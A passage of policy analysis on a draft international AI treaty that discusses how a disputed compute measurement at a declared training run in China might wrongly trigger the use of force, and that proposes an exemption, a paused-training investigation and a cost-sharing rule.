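One objection is that a dispute over how much computation a run used could escalate into an attack. Suppose the example run takes place in China and has a ceiling of 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP. The developer declares 3.1 x 10^24, but American analysts estimate 3.5 x 10^24 from power readings, which are a poor measure of computation. Under the draft's definitions, states are to assume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. If that rule is read literally, a disputed excess of 6% over the ceiling could meet one of the main conditions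 for using force, even though the model is for hospitals.

The drafters reply that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and that written rules make both the threat and its limits clearer. A state that takes a Protective Action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it must stop once the coalition confirms that the activity has ended. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, though the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The drafters also ask states not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocations, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to comply if its data centre has just been bombed.

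Force might still be defensible against a state secretly building a system that could kill everyone, but it makes no sense as a response to a small discrepancy at a heavily inspected site. An exemption could specify that a disputed figure from a declared run is never enough to justify a Protective Action, and that the presumption about superintelligence doesn't apply while inspectors have access.

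It could also require training to stop while the two sides investigate. The four-day replay of 60 segments would just fit within the draft's five-day limit. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping the example run for five days would cost about $250,000. If the developer's figure was right, the state that raised the concern could pay that cost.
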